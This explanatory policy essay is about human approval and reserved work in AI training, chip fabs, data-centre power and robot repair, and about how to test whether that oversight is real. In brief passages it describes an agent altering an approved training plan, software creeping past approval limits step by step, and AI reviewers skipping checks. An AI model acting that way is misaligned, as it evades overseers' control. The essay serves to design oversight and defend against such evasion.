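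*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval rights turn into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. A government would therefore have to choose a few points where approval matters most. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes five criteria for this choice: how much harm a wrong action would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Ghanem developed these criteria for software security, without new data, and notes that physical systems would need separate treatment because people often can't undo mistakes in them.

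### Seven points where a person could decide

The table applies the two kinds of rule to seven points in the production chain. The times are rough estimates, since nobody seems to have published measurements for these decisions.

| Point | Rule | What the person must know | Time needed | What refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Approval | The run's purpose, code, data, size and safeguards | Days to weeks | The run doesn't start, and existing models keep working |
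| Releasing a model that builds its successor | Approval | Test results, past misbehaviour, what the model may change | Weeks | The company keeps using the older model |
| Finalising a chip design | Approval | What the chip is for, what the checks covered, which faults remain | Days | Old chips stay in production and the new one is late |
| Changing a fab recipe | Approval outside set limits | Test-wafer results, affected products, the machine's recent history | Minutes to days | The old recipe stays in force |
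| Servicing lithography tools | Reserved work | How the machine works and how it tends to fail | Hours to days | The machine stays idle |
| Switching data-centre power | Approval to connect | Which circuits are live, what they supply, who is working on them | Minutes to hours | The hall stays without power |
| Robots that repair robots | Reserved work | How to find and replace worn parts | Hours | Broken robots pile up |

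**Training runs.** In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include an approval of this kind in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

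The upper limit is slightly below what developers used for near-leading models in 2025, so the treaty would stop frontier training rather than put a person in charge of it. A country that only wanted a human veto could use the same procedure with a higher limit. Refusing a run at this point harms hardly anyone, because the computers can run existing models in the meantime. The approval would also have to cover changes during the run, or an agent could get a harmless plan approved and then alter it. The draft deals with this by having officials approve a set of small changes in advance.

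**Successor models.** A company can let a model build its successor without ever offering that model to the public, so approval has to come before the company starts using the model for this work. The approver would depend heavily on test results, which may be incomplete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers can't list everything a flexible agent might do, and that thoroughly testing its longer tasks is too expensive for most organisations that use one. The approver could therefore grant permissions in stages. For example, the model might first propose experiments, then run small ones, and only later change its successor's training, with a new approval at each stage.

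*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, sets a more demanding standard. People would keep the key decisions, and anything a system did by itself would come with an estimated probability of failure and a justification for that estimate. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can shut them down. The chapter acknowledges that extending such proofs to AI systems is very ambitious.

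**Chip designs and recipes.** Software can check that a chip's layout matches its specification, but a person has to decide whether the specification is right. For instance, if a regulator wanted AI chips to report their location and the specification omitted that feature, a layout without it would pass every check. A person should review the specification before tape-out, because correcting it afterwards means making new masks and processing new wafers, which can take months.

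Recipe changes are far more frequent, so most of them need what Ghanem calls an action envelope, a set of limits within which the machine may act alone. For example, if an engineer approved deposition times between 49 and 52 seconds, the software could move from 50 to 51 seconds by itself but would need her approval for 56. The limits should stay fixed until she changes them. If the software could instead go 2 seconds beyond its last setting each time, it could move from 50 to 56 in three steps without her approval.

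An approval right would add little for lithography tools, because production depends on engineers' skilled manual work rather than their approval. A law could instead reserve certain repairs for people. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so inspectors would have to watch just one manufacturer and a small number of customers. Engineers would still lose leverage if the machines broke down less often.

**Power.** Connecting a circuit while someone is working on it can kill them, so a human check is worth the delay. Disconnecting a faulty circuit can't wait, and protective switches already do it automatically. The rule should therefore require human approval to turn power on, but not to turn it off in an emergency. A hand-operated switch would also let people stop a data centre whose software an attacker had taken over. Ghanem argues that only a stop control outside the compromised system would still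 work.

Robot repair is the point where a human requirement matters most for whether AI could sustain itself, and a rule would cost little today because hardly any robot repair industry exists. The human repairers' power would depend on how often the robots break. If robots failed at random once every 30 days on average and people refused to repair them, half would be idle after about three weeks. If they failed once every three years on average, it would take about two years. More reliable robots would therefore weaken the safeguard without their makers breaking any rule.

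### Testing whether the oversight is real

Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that an inspector can confirm that a fab has trained an engineer to sign recipe changes, but can't tell from the finished product whether the engineer is able to overturn a bad one. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the experiments on human supervisors support this point.

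*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls nominal oversight "fictional human oversight" and recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers can judge independently. Four measures could provide most of this information.

If someone outside an engineer's team plants 50 faulty proposals in a year and she catches 30, her true catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves almost everything, but not to rank two careful reviewers.

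The planted errors must include some that pass routine checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

Ghanem also proposes a way to measure whether a reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's:

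ratio = share of the machine's own faults missed / share of independently planted faults missed

A reviewer who misses 30% of the machine's own faults but only 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3, which suggests that the reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of faults as the machine. The test works for both human and AI reviewers. A company could use it to check whether its engineers do better if they record their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

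Refusal rates are informative only when errors are common enough. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad and an engineer has approved all of the last 20,000, she has let through about 20 bad ones. If one in 10,000 is bad and she has approved 2,000 in a row, there was probably nothing to refuse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high refusal rate doesn't prove good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases as well. An inspector should also check whether refusals were upheld. If managers overturned 18 of an engineer's 20 refusals, she had no real authority.

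**Time per decision.** An engineer with 300 proposals in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. If a competent colleague needs four minutes to read the charts, the engineer can properly review at most 120 in a shift. An inspector could compare the two times without knowing anything about deposition. Records of review time can mislead, though, because a window may stay open for four minutes with nobody looking at it.

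**Staffing counts.** Where work is reserved for humans, inspectors can arrive unannounced and count the technicians on shift, but this doesn't show whether production needs them. To test that, inspectors could have the technicians stop work for a day and record how much output falls. They would also have to look for idle machines that could replace the technicians, since a fab with fifty unused robots would pass a headcount.

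Companies can manipulate most of these measures. For example, engineers who must refuse 1% of proposals will find 1% to refuse. Planted errors are the hardest to game, as long as nobody tells the reviewers which errors were planted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests auditing a sample of approvals.

### When a company keeps the person without a rule

A company has a financial reason to keep a reviewer if the losses she prevents are worth more to it than her wages and the delay she causes:

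chance of an error × share caught × size of the loss × share of the loss the company bears > wages + delay

Suppose each recipe change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $1,000 per change, and an engineer who catches half of such cases prevents $500 of it. If her time and the delay cost $250, the company gains $250 per review and doesn't need a law to make it keep her. But if customers or neighbours bear nine tenths of the loss, her review saves the company only $50 and still costs it $250, so the company would let her go.

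She can lose her place in other ways too:

| What changes | Value to the company | Cost | Does she stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 | $250 | Yes |
| The company bears a tenth of the loss | $50 | $250 | No |
| Errors fall to 1 in 100,000 | $50 | $250 | No |
| She catches only one error in five | $200 | $250 | No |
| Faster production makes delay more expensive | $500 | $600 | No |

The company has the same incentive to dismiss her in the second and third rows, but the total losses differ. In the second row, where the company bears only a tenth of the loss, dismissing her saves $250 but causes $500 of expected losses, mostly to other people, which a mandate would prevent. In the third row, where the software is ten times as reliable, dismissing her saves $250 and causes only $50 of expected losses in total. A mandate would then waste $200 per review, unless keeping people involved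 has benefits beyond preventing those losses. People who fear losing control of AI believe it does, but nobody has a credible estimate of what those benefits are worth.

Making the company pay for all the damage could keep the engineer in place without a mandate. This works for ruined wafers, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If an AI system could cause a disaster costing a hundred times its developer's assets, the developer would face at most a hundredth of the loss, even if courts worked perfectly.

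Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar condition in minutes. Checking pays as long as the AI's error rate is above

time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one found)

In his example, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with one that was missed. Checking saves time on average if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If the worker expects others to deal with most of the consequences and counts only one of those ten hours, the threshold rises to 10%. That worker would stop checking a machine even if almost one in ten of its drafts contained an error.

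A company also has to know how reliable its software is before it can safely drop the review. Lijo calculates that a company would need 352 carefully checked drafts with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. In the recipe example, if the company bears the whole loss, the review is no longer worth its cost once fewer than 1 change in 20,000 is bad. Confirming that would take about 60,000 faultless changes, or 20 months at 100 a day. A careful company could therefore keep the engineer employed for a while.

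Anyone who trusts an optimistic error rate may drop the checks too soon. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, not people. When he told a reviewer that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

The choice of software also affects the cost. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A company wanting to keep human review affordable could choose software that is easier to check.

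### Rivals, relocation and promises

Suppose a fab makes 1,000 recipe changes a day and bears a tenth of any loss. Dropping the reviews would save it $200 per change, or $73 million a year. If one chipmaker does this, its competitors have to follow or accept lower profits. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, waiting for a person takes up a larger share of each project, so the pressure to drop the reviews grows even if wages don't rise.

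This is the mechanism behind Smith's "brute economic forces". In Noahpinion, he expects human involvement to become uneconomical wherever data is plentiful, machines' outputs are easy to verify, and there is no physical bottleneck. Routine recipe changes nearly meet all three conditions, since the fab measures its films anyway, while repairing a lithography machine meets none of them well. If he is right, people will disappear first from the approval points where only a rule keeps them. He also doubts that biology laboratories around the world, including in China, would insist on human involvement if full automation made them more productive.

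Companies might also move to a country without the rule. An AI developer could rent computers abroad and transfer a model there far faster than a chipmaker could build a new fab, which takes years, so a national approval rule is easier to escape for training runs than for fabs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped frontier development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. These 2025 estimates are for a complete halt. A one-week review would reduce a country's lead much less, so a review requirement might last longer than a halt.

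Voluntary promises don't solve this problem, because a company can withdraw one when keeping it hurts the business. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivalry puts the most pressure on a company that is only slightly ahead.

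On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None gives a person the right to approve a training run or reserves any work for people.

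Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the accord is not a law and sets no common auditor or testing method. Duball interprets it as a decision to stick with self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord could still help a later mandate, because auditors who already examine a company's controls could also plant errors and measure review times. The accord's text also allows that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

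### Chokepoints and treaty inspectors

The chip industry is unusually easy to regulate because few companies can do the hardest steps. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, most of them on a process that probably only two or three of its plants support. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes EUV machines. If governments controlled access to these suppliers, a company that moved to escape a rule would have trouble getting chips. China's growing domestic chip industry would make this control incomplete.

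The MIRI draft would use these chokepoints to monitor every new AI chip from the fab until a declared data centre installed it. Production would stop at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor, and the United States and China could jointly limit how many chips the world made each year. Inspectors might also stay permanently at data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant and doesn't let slaughterhouses operate without a government inspector on site.

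But monitoring chips does not require people to staff fabs. An inspector can count the chips leaving a plant without knowing whether people or robots made them. A fully automated fab could comply with every rule on chip production in the draft. By contrast, a slaughterhouse must by law stop its line when the inspector is absent, even though the workers could continue without her.

The draft might even help to end the dependence on human labour. It restricts research on better AI chips and on how to make them, which could slow some automation in fabs. But it permits and encourages research on industrial automation and on robots for specific tasks, as long as this doesn't advance AI's general abilities. This might well include robots that repair lithography machines. Negotiators who wanted people to remain necessary would have to add a limit on such robots, which the inspectors could enforce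 during their existing visits.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various controls are. It finds no technical obstacle to shutting down a fab in a way that other countries can verify, for instance from satellite images and electricity use. Setting up inspections of working fabs or placing auditors inside AI companies would take significant effort. Verifying that new chips contain built-in monitoring isn't possible yet. The paper doesn't rate staffing rules, but an inspector who can check which chips a fab makes could probably count its technicians too.

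Scher and colleagues also outline a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which would be easier to verify than limits on how people use chips. A moratorium would slow AI down but wouldn't preserve anyone's role in making it. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty, so the monitoring that a staffing rule could build on doesn't exist.

### Objections to a mandate

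The objection about cost is right for frequent adjustments that software makes better than people do, but it is weaker for rare decisions. A five-day review lengthens a three-month training run by about 5%, and the computers can do other work during the review.

Another AI system might provide the second opinion more cheaply. Ghanem cites an experiment in which having three programs written by coding agents vote on each answer cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But the programs often shared the remaining failures, and reviewers working from the same specification can all miss a mistake in it. Ghanem concludes that people should decide what a system is for, answer for its results and be able to stop it. None of these roles requires people to approve individual actions, so the argument supports requiring approval at a few points rather than for every action.

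Reserving work for people could also preserve dangerous jobs. A law that kept machines out of mines would keep people breathing dust underground. No safety policy should depend on the forced or child labour that researchers have found in some mineral supply chains. A legislature could reserve only work that is reasonably safe, such as repairs to lithography machines once the hazardous parts are shut off. Remote control is another option, because it removes the miner from danger while still requiring a human operator. But it would be a weaker safeguard, because a company could quickly replace that operator with software.

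In an emergency, waiting for approval can cause the disaster that the rule is meant to prevent. An action envelope solves this by letting the machine act at once, although Ghanem would limit it to actions that people can reverse in a tolerable time. Closing a valve during a gas leak qualifies, since someone can open it again. When lives are at risk, a fab may reasonably also allow actions that cause permanent damage, such as shutting down a machine in a way that ruins its wafers.

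A mandate might also give the false reassurance that Green warned about. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies make to look greener than they are. They argue that companies can also benefit legally from having a human involved in name only. The EU's proposed AI liability rules, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a part. This gave companies a reason to say someone was involved without explaining what that person did.

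A legislature could reduce this risk by preventing companies from using a reviewer's signature to lower their liability, and by making them publish what share of planted errors their reviewers catch. If an engineer caught only 5%, the company would have to give her more time, better information or fewer decisions. If none of these helped, the regulator should stop counting her approval as a safeguard and restrict what the machine may do.
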